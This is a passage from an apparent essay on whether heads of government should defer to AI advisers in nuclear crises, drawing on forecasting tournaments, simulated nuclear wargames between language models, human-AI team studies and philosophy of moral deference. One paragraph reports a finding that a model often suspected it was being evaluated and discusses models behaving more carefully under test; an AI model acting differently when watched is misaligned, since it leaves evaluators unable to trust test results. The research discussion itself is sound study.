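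Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus show similar progress. By September 2026, an AI had won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026), down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

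The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this does not show that the two teams are equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could be about six points better. Which AI a government uses also matters. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

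Professional forecasters are unusually good at predicting events, and politicians are not selected for this skill. If the best AI systems match the professionals, they probably beat most heads of government on the same questions, although nobody has tested this. But the cup covers a wide variety of events, so a high score does not show how good a system is at forecasting geopolitics, and it is even weaker evidence of how well the system would recognise an attack.

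There is also evidence that the skill does not carry over fully to conditional questions, such as "If we raise the alert, will the rival attack?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), based partly on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that when the institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions such as "Will the rival attack this month?" The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. New measurements are due within months.

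A leader usually wants to know what an action would cause, which is harder still. Suppose leaders mostly raise alerts when an attack is already likely. Attacks will then follow alerts more often than they follow periods without one, even if alerts prevent some attacks. An adviser that had learned this pattern could correctly report that an attack was more likely given an alert, and the leader might wrongly conclude that the alert would provoke one.

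Nobody can replay a real crisis to find out what would have happened otherwise, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. This lets them check answers to causal questions, but only about the game.

Forecasters with a good general record can still do badly on a subject where the past is a poor guide. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, at 5% for the year, and AI has since solved one. The past might also be a poor guide in a nuclear crisis. If so, human and AI advisers might both be wrong, and their agreement would be less reassuring than usual.

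### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was also a small chance that an accident would make a move more aggressive than the model had chosen.

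In roughly 650 choices, no model ever took any of the eight options that involved some concession, such as accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Most players used tactical nuclear weapons at some point. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of accidents, although it had already chosen extreme moves both times.

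If the 650 choices had been independent, the bound above would put the rate of concessions below 0.5%. But each choice depended on what had already happened in the game. If each game is treated as a single case, the results show only that concessions would probably occur in fewer than 13% of such games.

Win rates reversed when the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
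|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The numbers are small, and a player that wins half its games in the long run still has about a 6% chance of losing four in a row. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effect from that of other differences between the scenarios. Still, the models' play in games without a deadline was a poor guide to how they played with one.

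The models' predictions are more relevant to the missile adviser than their moves are. In the open-ended games, they were often good at predicting an opponent's moves. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. Under deadlines, some predictions were disastrously wrong. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats. That past behaviour was misleading evidence because GPT-5.2's incentives had changed. A missile adviser trained on peacetime movements could fail in the same way.

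These models played the role of leaders rather than advisers. A player has to choose a move and tries to win, while the missile adviser only has to identify what a movement is. Payne's results therefore do not show that a language model would give a leader belligerent advice. They also cannot show whether human leaders would have done better, because no humans played the same games.

A larger study comes closer to advice because its models had to recommend what a state should do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Half were about how far to escalate a crisis, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the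 stakes. They gave each prompt to every model five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, since every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. Averaged across models, the rate was 31% when the adviser was helping North Korea and about 10% when it was helping the United States. Part of this difference could be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

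All five runs of a model gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent at 72%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least at 25%. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that the model might recommend something different if asked again.

The benchmark has no correct answers and no human results for comparison, so it cannot show that any model gave bad advice. Experts might disagree as much as the models did. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. The multiple-choice format also left out options such as private signals to the other side. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses.

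Inconsistency would be more informative on a factual question such as whether the missiles are on exercise. If two runs of the same adviser give different answers, at least one is wrong, so an adviser whose runs disagree on 30% of such questions must be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. A government can work this out without knowing any of the right answers. It could use this test to reject some bad advisers quickly, but not to confirm that an adviser is good, because one that gave the same wrong answer on every run would pass.

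A government could make an adviser more consistent by asking it the same question five times and taking the most common answer. It would then need a record of how reliable that whole procedure is. The record would also have to cover the same version of the model, the same searchable documents and the same wording of the question. Jensen and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the versions they tested, and that a model set up for real use may behave differently. A government that replaced its adviser with a newer model would probably get a better one, but it could not use the old model's record as proof of the new one's reliability.

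In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model often suspected it was being evaluated. This makes test results a weaker guide to how a model will behave in use, because the 3/n calculation assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases that matter. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, even 300 flawless test cases may be weak evidence of what it will do when it believes the situation is real. A model might also mistake a real nuclear crisis for another simulation, because a real crisis looks much like the scenarios in these studies.

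### Leaders choose human advisers on thinner records

Defenders of deference can reply that no human adviser could pass these tests. An intelligence chief may have lived through two or three serious crises, and usually nobody has recorded how accurate the chief's judgments were. Reputation is a poor substitute for such a record. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected geopolitical analysts often disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. They could not all have been right, though all had the credentials to advise a president. If leaders may rely on such people, it seems unfair to require an AI adviser to handle 300 crises without error.

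This reply is right about the standard, because Raz's test compares following the adviser with what the leader would otherwise do. A leader who rejects an AI because nobody has proved it safe may instead trust a general for whom the evidence of reliability is even weaker. The leader's own judgement has no proven record in nuclear crises either.

But a record is only part of what a leader knows about a human adviser. The leader can ask former colleagues about a general's judgement, and has a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong when they are tired, frightened or ambitious. This knowledge is far from perfect, but it helps the leader guess when the general's advice is likely to be bad. An AI system may fail in ways that nobody around the leader has seen before, such as changing its recommendation because someone asked the same question twice. Whether the adviser shares the leader's aims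 is a further question for both humans and AI systems.

AI systems are also much easier to test than human advisers. A government can run one on thousands of archived missile movements in a day, then change a single detail in each and run it again, which would be impractical with an intelligence chief. The limited track records of human advisers therefore don't justify buying an AI adviser without testing it, because the government could have gathered some of the missing evidence about the AI.

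Leaders also tend to make limited use of advisers with short track records. They hear from several, ask them to argue, and rarely let one person's verdict settle a question on which a war depends. The comparison with human advisers supports using an AI in the same limited way, if people can in fact treat its advice like that. It does not support letting the AI's verdict replace the leader's judgement, because three correct calls in three crises, whether by a general or a program, leave open an error rate of up to 63%.

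## Whether a leader's own check improves the result

Leaders who are unsure of an adviser will want to check its verdicts before acting on them. Preemptionists expect this to lower accuracy, since the leader is the worse judge. Defenders of weighing expect leaders to catch some of the adviser's errors. Either side can be right, depending on which verdicts the leader overrules.

### When an override helps

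Suppose the adviser answers only "exercise" or "attack", and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A leader who overrules the adviser is then right exactly when the adviser is wrong. So overruling raises accuracy only if the adviser is wrong in more than half of the cases in which the leader overrules it.

In 1,000 calls, an adviser that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors. The table compares three leaders who use it:

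| What the leader does | Adviser errors left standing | Right verdicts spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrules 80 verdicts, 50 of them wrong | 50 | 30 | 92% |
| Overrules 200 verdicts, 60 of them wrong | 40 | 140 | 82% |

The leader who overrules 200 verdicts catches the most errors but has the worst results. That leader could still truthfully cite 60 cases of correctly overruling the AI.

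Only one in ten of the adviser's verdicts is wrong, so to improve the result by overruling it, a leader must be more than five times better than chance at picking out the wrong ones. Disagreement alone is not a good enough guide. If the leader's and adviser's errors are independent, the leader in the missile example disagrees with the adviser in 340 of the 1,000 cases, but the adviser is wrong in only 70 of them. A leader who overruled it every time they disagreed would return to 70% accuracy. The leader would also have no reason to question the adviser's other 30 errors, because the leader makes the same ones.

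To do better than the adviser alone, the leader needs some way of telling when they are right to disagree with it. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a 2026 paper, models this using the correlation between the partners' errors and how well each partner's confidence tracks its accuracy. Suppose the leader feels certain in 100 of the 1,000 cases and is right in 95 of those. With independent errors, the leader and adviser would disagree in about 14 of the 100, and the leader would be right in nine or ten of them. Overruling the adviser only in those 14 cases would raise accuracy from 90% to 90.5%, a small gain even though this leader's confidence is unusually trustworthy.

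A useful check can also become harmful when the adviser improves. The leader who overrules 80 verdicts corrects half of the adviser's errors and wrongly overrules one in 30 of its right verdicts. If a new model is right 99% of the time and the leader's habits stay the same, then in 1,000 verdicts the leader will correct five of the ten errors but wrongly overrule 33 right verdicts, which lowers accuracy to 96.2%. This leader's check helps only while the adviser is wrong more than about 6% of the time.

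### Unequal stakes

If a missed attack is 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, it is worthwhile for the leader to overrule a verdict of "exercise" when the chance of an attack is above 1/(1 + 5.7), or about 15%, but to overrule a verdict of "attack" only when the chance of an exercise is above about 85%.

Suppose the leader overruled "exercise" in 100 of the table's 200 overrides and "attack" in the other 100, and the adviser was wrong in 30 of each. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed attack as 5.7, overruling "exercise" catches 30 attacks but causes 70 false alarms, which prevents 171 units of harm and causes 70. Overruling "attack" avoids 30 false alarms but misses 70 attacks, which prevents 30 units and causes 399. The leader should keep overruling "exercise" and stop overruling "attack", although both kinds of override lower accuracy by the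 same amount.

Raising the alert is not always the safe choice, however. If a false alarm could itself start a war, it might be as bad as a missed attack or worse, and a hunch would then be a poor reason to raise the alert.

### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of a justified override. A formula that has usually been right about a professor predicts from his habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. But an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, so the observer should ignore its prediction.

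The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because the formula doesn't account for it, and it is easy to verify and almost decisive. The observer's impression that the professor looked tired would also be new information, but much less decisive. If the adviser gives a 90% chance of an exercise rather than an attack, a new fact makes an attack more likely than not only if that fact is more than nine times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. The rival president's evasive phone call was only three times as likely before an attack, so it is not enough. A report from a trusted source that the rival had issued launch orders could be enough, if the adviser had not already taken it into account.

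Unequal stakes also reduce how strong the new evidence must be. If a missed attack is 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, a new fact justifies raising the alert even if it is only about 1.6 times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is, so the phone call would be enough.

People can easily persuade themselves that they have found a broken leg. The best evidence on how often they are right comes from American bail judges. An algorithm predicts whether defendants will miss court or be arrested again if released, and recommends release or detention, but the judge can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, which distinguishes judges who are worse at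 predicting what defendants will do from those who are merely more cautious. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, warns that the sample was small, at 62 judges, so only about six did so.

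The better and worse judges had similar experience, and overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants. A leader whose predecessor had missed an attack might overrule "exercise" verdicts for much the same reason.

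*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews other research and finds that people usually depart from algorithms at the wrong times. It mentions one exception, from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

These results favour preemptionists in the case of typical overrides. They do not refute the total evidence view, because that view recommends giving evidence its proper weight, which most of these judges evidently did not do. The limited version of preemptionism also fits the successful judges, who seem to have gained by using facts the algorithm did not have.

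### Whether pairs beat the better partner

Most experiments on human-AI teams compare how well people, an AI and the two together perform, without studying individual overrides. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. The teams did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

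According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI pairs gained 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the better partner but lost 0.54 when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. If people could only accept or reverse the AI's answer, they must have reversed four more right answers than wrong ones in every 100 cases.

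Even with better AI, people and AI working together still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs did an average of 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better partner. The second comparison uses only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, and leaving out the unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The experiments also vary widely and include creative tasks, so the average is a poor guide to any particular decision. Few of them can have used the latest models, because the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers.

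Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, but it makes sense in the missile example. The leader can contribute something new by supplying a fact the adviser lacks or deciding how much risk to accept, but reinterpreting the satellite pictures only repeats the adviser's work less well.

### Following and refusing advice

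A human check can fail because people accept wrong advice (automation bias) or reject right advice (algorithm aversion). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its advice was right.

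People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate rose to 25% among those who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often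 when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and cared little whether it was an AI or a human. That is encouraging, since an adviser's testing is a much better reason to trust it than its being human or an AI.

The results on algorithm aversion are less clear. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. They say the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But it includes 516 of the roughly 524 trials in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets did five easy rounds each, with advice in about four-ninths of them). It therefore seems to count many trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. If so, the true rate of aversion was much lower.

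Neither experiment tested an adviser known to be better than the participants, since the AI was right only half the time. The comparison also cannot show that military training made the cadets more careful, because the army selects its cadets and the public had answered three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

A more reliable adviser may make people less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. He concludes that the best joint results may sometimes require a worse AI. Choosing a worse AI would make little sense for missile warnings, but a government could keep its analysts alert by adding known errors to practice cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* also reports that experts often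 struggle to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them.

People may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist, compared similar bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This would make sense if judges expected less blame for a mistake the algorithm had also made. A leader who expects an inquiry after every crisis has a similar incentive, and may hesitate to overrule the adviser even when it has clearly missed a decisive fact.

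### Reasons that invite trust

In November 2026, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argued that the step-by-step reasoning language models display is unsuitable for finding mistakes in their answers. The displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary of them. The paper cites research in which an explanation increased trust even when its content was random. It recommends discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers.

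The paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and it does not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people's performance improved more when the AI explained its answer, though this result is exploratory too. Explanations might help only by persuading people to follow an AI that judges better than they do, in which case they would also make the AI's errors more persuasive. A leader can probably use an explanation most safely by looking for facts that staff can check, such as a claim that no warheads have left storage.

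Leaders may also choose advisers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the United States and Britain saw three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. One adviser appealed to the participant's values and recommended the option they favoured. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

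Participants chose to consult the third adviser 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. This suggests that people do not always want an adviser that agrees with them, which is encouraging if leaders should hear objections. But the preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Participants were also warier of giving the AI a larger role. They refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one and in 38% of choices about letting one act for them. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether participants chose well. On a factual question such as the one about the missiles, sharing the leader's values would not make an adviser more accurate.

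### The *Vincennes*

A human check failed on July 3, 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane approached, and they mistook it for an F-14 fighter. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system was right and the crew overrode it.

The official investigation supports much of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that investigators found the airliner was climbing inside its air corridor, not diving outside it as the first official account had stated. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the overwrought sailors had misread the radar data and given their captain false information.

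But the machine also contributed to the error. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the captain asked about the aircraft using its original track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American navy jet. The answer, that 4474 was descending, was true of the jet. A leader who defers to an excellent adviser could be misled in the same way by asking it about the wrong set of pictures.

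A nearby American ship, the *Sides*, also had the airliner on radar. Its captain, David Carlson, correctly concluded that it was a civilian aircraft, but he did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave its crew better information than he had. The disaster therefore involved too much deference, on Carlson's part, as well as too little.

In 2003, failures in the American Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the system's identification failed and the operators' established practice was to leave the decision to the automated settings. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with Aegis, concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently and their training and procedures can build in a bias towards automation.

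### From cadets and judges to heads of government

No one has run experiments like these on heads of government. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because it is a job for fairly junior military personnel, not for "elites working in the White House". Their results are more relevant to the analysts who prepare a leader's briefing than to the leader.

A leader has some advantages over the participants. A leader may have hours rather than seconds to make a decision about missiles, and has staff who can check a suspicious detail. Leaders also learn things from private conversations that are not in any adviser's data. The successful bail judges seem to have benefited from such information.

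But leaders get much less practice than judges, and even most judges overruled the algorithm badly. A person whose overrides were no better than a coin toss would have less than a 2% chance of being right in at least 50 out of 80, so a record like that would be fairly good evidence of skill. A president who overruled the adviser three times in a term would have almost no evidence either way. Confidence would not make up for that lack of evidence, especially if it came from winning elections rather than from judging missile movements correctly.

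Heads of government could therefore be better or worse than bail judges at overruling an AI, and a government would be unwise to assume that its leader belongs with the successful 10%. It could test its analysts by having them record which routine verdicts they would overrule, and why, before anyone knows the answers. After a few hundred cases, it would know which kinds of objection had identified real errors. If objections based on facts the adviser lacked had usually been right, the leader could give them more weight than an analyst's feeling that the pictures looked wrong.

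## Whether reliability about facts extends to choices between values

Analysts can find out which of their objections to the adviser are sound because a missile movement eventually turns out to have been an exercise or an attack. But no later event can show whether a leader accepted the right amount of danger to avoid a mistaken war, because that is a choice about what matters and how much.

### The same probability, opposite decisions

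Suppose the leader is considering a strike on the missiles before the rival can launch them. The strike would kill 20,000 people in the rival country, whatever the missiles were doing there. If the leader waits and an attack comes, 60,000 of the leader's own citizens will die. If the leader waits and it was an exercise, nobody will. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the chance that a strike would start a longer war.)

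Let p be the probability of an attack, and let w be the number of foreign deaths that the leader considers as bad as the death of one citizen. Counted in foreign deaths, the expected losses are

waiting: p × w × 60,000

striking: 20,000

Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when p × w is more than one-third. With the 21% chance of an attack worked out earlier, the decision depends on w:

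| Weight on a citizen's life (w) | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from striking | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,600 | 20,000 | Wait |
| 2 | 25,200 | 20,000 | Strike |

Two leaders with these weights agree about the missiles but do opposite things. The decision changes at a weight of about 1.6, and people who all think that a government may put its own citizens first could easily disagree about whether the weight should be that high. The facts still matter, since a 10% chance of an attack would raise that threshold to about 3.3.

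Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think killing 20,000 people who may only be on a military exercise is much worse than failing to stop somebody else from killing 20,000. Weighting deaths by nationality cannot capture that difference. Minimising expected deaths is itself a moral position, so an adviser that used this formula would not be neutral.

If the adviser reports only "strike", the leader learns that its p × w is above one-third, but not the value of either. An adviser that put the chance of an attack at 40% and counted every life equally would recommend a strike, and so would one that put the chance at 5% and counted each citizen as seven foreigners. A leader might willingly follow the first but be horrified by the second. If two advisers agreed on every probability and differed only in w, testing them on missile movements could not distinguish them.

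The adviser could instead make its recommendation conditional. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models an expert who can tell someone either to act or to act only if some condition holds. Half of all actions in the model are good, so unconditional advice to act is right half the time, however competent the expert is. A competent expert does better by giving the condition. The person advised can then also check whether the condition predicts good actions, which would expose an incompetent expert.

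In the model the condition is a fact about the world, but a missile adviser could also state a condition about values. It could report the 21% and add that striking has the lower expected loss only for someone who counts one citizen as more than about 1.6 foreigners. The leader's staff could check that arithmetic in a minute, but the leader would have to choose the weight.

Even then, some apparent facts would contain value judgements. Somebody has to choose whether the 60,000 includes injuries as well as deaths, and whether to stop counting after a week or after ten years.

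### Which decisions a people should make for itself

If somebody has to supply the weight, in principle the adviser could. Raz's independence condition might rule that out, because it reserves matters where deciding for oneself is more important than acting rightly. But Raz conceded that the condition mostly frames the problem and does little to solve it, so the answer depends on his reasons for reserving a decision. *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish translation of his 2006 article, gives several, all drawn from the lives of individual people.

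One reason for leaders to make decisions without the adviser is practice. Parents let their children decide a growing range of things, even when the parents would choose better, because the children will often have nobody else to rely on. This applies quite well to governments, since an adviser could break down or fall to a cyberattack just when a leader needed it. Parents start children on small decisions, though, so the need for practice supports drills in which the cabinet handles an imaginary crisis without the adviser, but gives little support to ignoring the adviser in a real one.

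Raz also thought that some things are only possible for people who decide for themselves. In some cultures parents choose whom their children marry, but in others a person can't marry through an agent or on a superior's orders. A few national decisions are like this. If a government apologised for an old massacre because a system had calculated that apologising would have the best effects, the survivors could fairly reply that nobody had really apologised. Adopting a constitution or choosing independence also seems to be valuable partly because the people chose it. By contrast, the value of a decision about a missile base depends almost entirely on what happens to the people near the missiles.

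Raz's remaining reason is that we are not wholly ourselves if agents, automatons or superiors make too many of our decisions. It rests on the value of autonomy, of people partly creating their own lives, and of his reasons it applies least well to leaders. A head of government who decides whether to strike is mostly shaping other people's lives, and it would be monstrous to accept a greater risk to them for the sake of the leader's self-creation. Kirby adds that autonomy in Raz's sense presupposes a choice between genuinely diverse and valuable options. A leader choosing between a possible massacre abroad and a possible massacre at home hardly has such a choice.

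Perhaps the autonomy at stake belongs to the people as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* holds that most reasons for respecting individual autonomy have counterparts for groups. The important exception is that an agent is right to treat her own judgements about what to do as authoritative, because only she can initiate her own actions. A state acts only when particular people give orders and others carry them out, so its claim to decide for itself has to come from what self-government does for its members, or from their right to share in it.

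That claim is strongest for general policy. If a country strikes first, its citizens have to live with having done so. They have good reason to want a say in how their government weighs foreign lives against their own, and a democratic right to choose such ends. They have time to argue about this in parliament and at elections, but not once the launchers are moving. At that point, the independence condition gives the leader little reason to prefer a personal view of w to one the country has already settled.

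Raz's example of medicines suggests where to draw the line in less dramatic cases. He thought drug safety was not a personal matter and people could leave it to the law and the experts behind it, but they might well feel they should decide for themselves whether to take a drug. Similarly, a government could defer to an adviser on how well a vaccine works and still let parliament decide whether to make vaccination compulsory.

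### Deferring about right and wrong

The argument so far has been about who is entitled to choose. It leaves open whether those who choose should listen to a source that knows more about right and wrong. Kirby describes Raz as a realist about reasons, meaning that people can have a reason to do something even if they don't believe they have it. If that is true of how much weight to give foreign lives, some answers are better than others, and an adviser might be better at finding them.

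Moral deference is accepting a moral claim purely on another person's word. Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* illustrates what seems odd about it with the arctic foxes of Kamchatka. If somebody told you how far the foxes range, nobody would mind if you still had no other reason to believe it 20 years later. But it seems a little troubling to believe purely on somebody's word that hunting the foxes to extinction is wrong, and it seems worse if you still haven't found a reason of your own after 20 years.

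Alison Hills argued in 2009 that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, though she allowed that they probably should in some situations. On her view, being told that something is wrong can give you knowledge but not understanding, which involves grasping why it is wrong. According to Jones and Schroeter (2014), she thinks people need this understanding to be virtuous and to act for the reasons that justify what they do. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that Hills and Sarah McGrath both argued that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. On this view, a leader who calls off a strike only because the adviser judged it wrong would do the right thing but not deserve much credit, because the people at the base would not have been among the leader's reasons.

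Moral deference may look suspicious for other reasons. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers the possibility that there is no moral knowledge, in which case an adviser would have nothing to be reliable about. McGrath (2011) raised a puzzle for people who think morality is like other areas of inquiry, where deferring to experts is normal. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that moral deference looks suspicious because it looks like deferring to an equal, which is suspicious on any subject. If so, the suspicion should fade, but only once a leader knows that an adviser is better at moral questions.

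David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference* (2014) by treating moral uncertainty as a kind of risk. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Deferring to a moral expert who is less likely than you to be mistaken reduces that risk, so it can be admirable and even required. Enoch agrees that deference feels fishy. He explains this by the emotions connected with moral judgement, which respond to the particular things that make an act good or bad, such as someone's pain, and not to the bare thought that the act is wrong. He adds that any opaque moral evidence causes the same unease, which would presumably include a verdict from a system that cannot explain its verdicts.

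These positions are closer than they look. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* suggests that learning a moral truth without deferring may always be better, but that avoiding the risk of acting impermissibly may nearly always matter more. Knutzen similarly proposes a standing presumption against moral deference that other reasons can outweigh. Urgency is one such reason, since people can suspend judgement and keep thinking when nothing has to be done yet.

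### A leader acting for millions

The moral credit a leader earns by thinking a decision through personally is a weak reason to refuse help. If a strike is wrong, that credit doesn't help the people it kills. Enoch's argument on this point applies even more strongly to a head of government than to a private person, because so much of the risk falls on others.

But his argument applies only if the adviser is a moral expert, and the leader needs good grounds for thinking that it is. The missile record doesn't provide them. A government could test the adviser on moral questions to which nearly everyone accepts the answer, such as whether to bomb a hospital for revenge, and reject it if it failed. Passing would be little evidence that the adviser is right about w, because thoughtful people disagree about w and there is no agreed answer to check against. I think Enoch is right that a leader should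 defer to a known moral expert, but his argument gives a leader hardly any reason to defer to an AI system on the value of foreign lives.

Urgency also does less to justify deference than one might expect. A crisis is urgent, but a government has years beforehand to discuss how it would weigh such risks. If a leader first asks an AI about w when the launchers are already moving, the need is urgent mainly because the government neglected the question earlier. Taking the AI's answer might then be the least bad option left, but a government that planned to do so every time would be deferring in the chronic and unnecessary way that Knutzen objects to.

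Understanding also helps when circumstances change, with values as well as facts. Suppose the leader knows only that the adviser set w at 1.2, and then learns that most of the 20,000 are children at a school beside the base. The leader won't know whether 1.2 still applies. Someone who understood the reasons for the number would know whether those reasons depended on the victims being soldiers.

Leaders need not rely only on their own conscience. Jones and Schroeter disagree with Hills, arguing that people can act for moral reasons they have learned from others, and that deliberating well together can require some deference. They warn that too much self-trust can derail a discussion. A minister who has lived through a bombardment may see something about civilian suffering that a leader does not, and may be right without being able to argue for it. An AI adviser has no such experience, but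 it can point out a consideration that everyone in the room has missed. The leader can then assess that consideration directly, which involves much less deference than adopting the adviser's conclusion.

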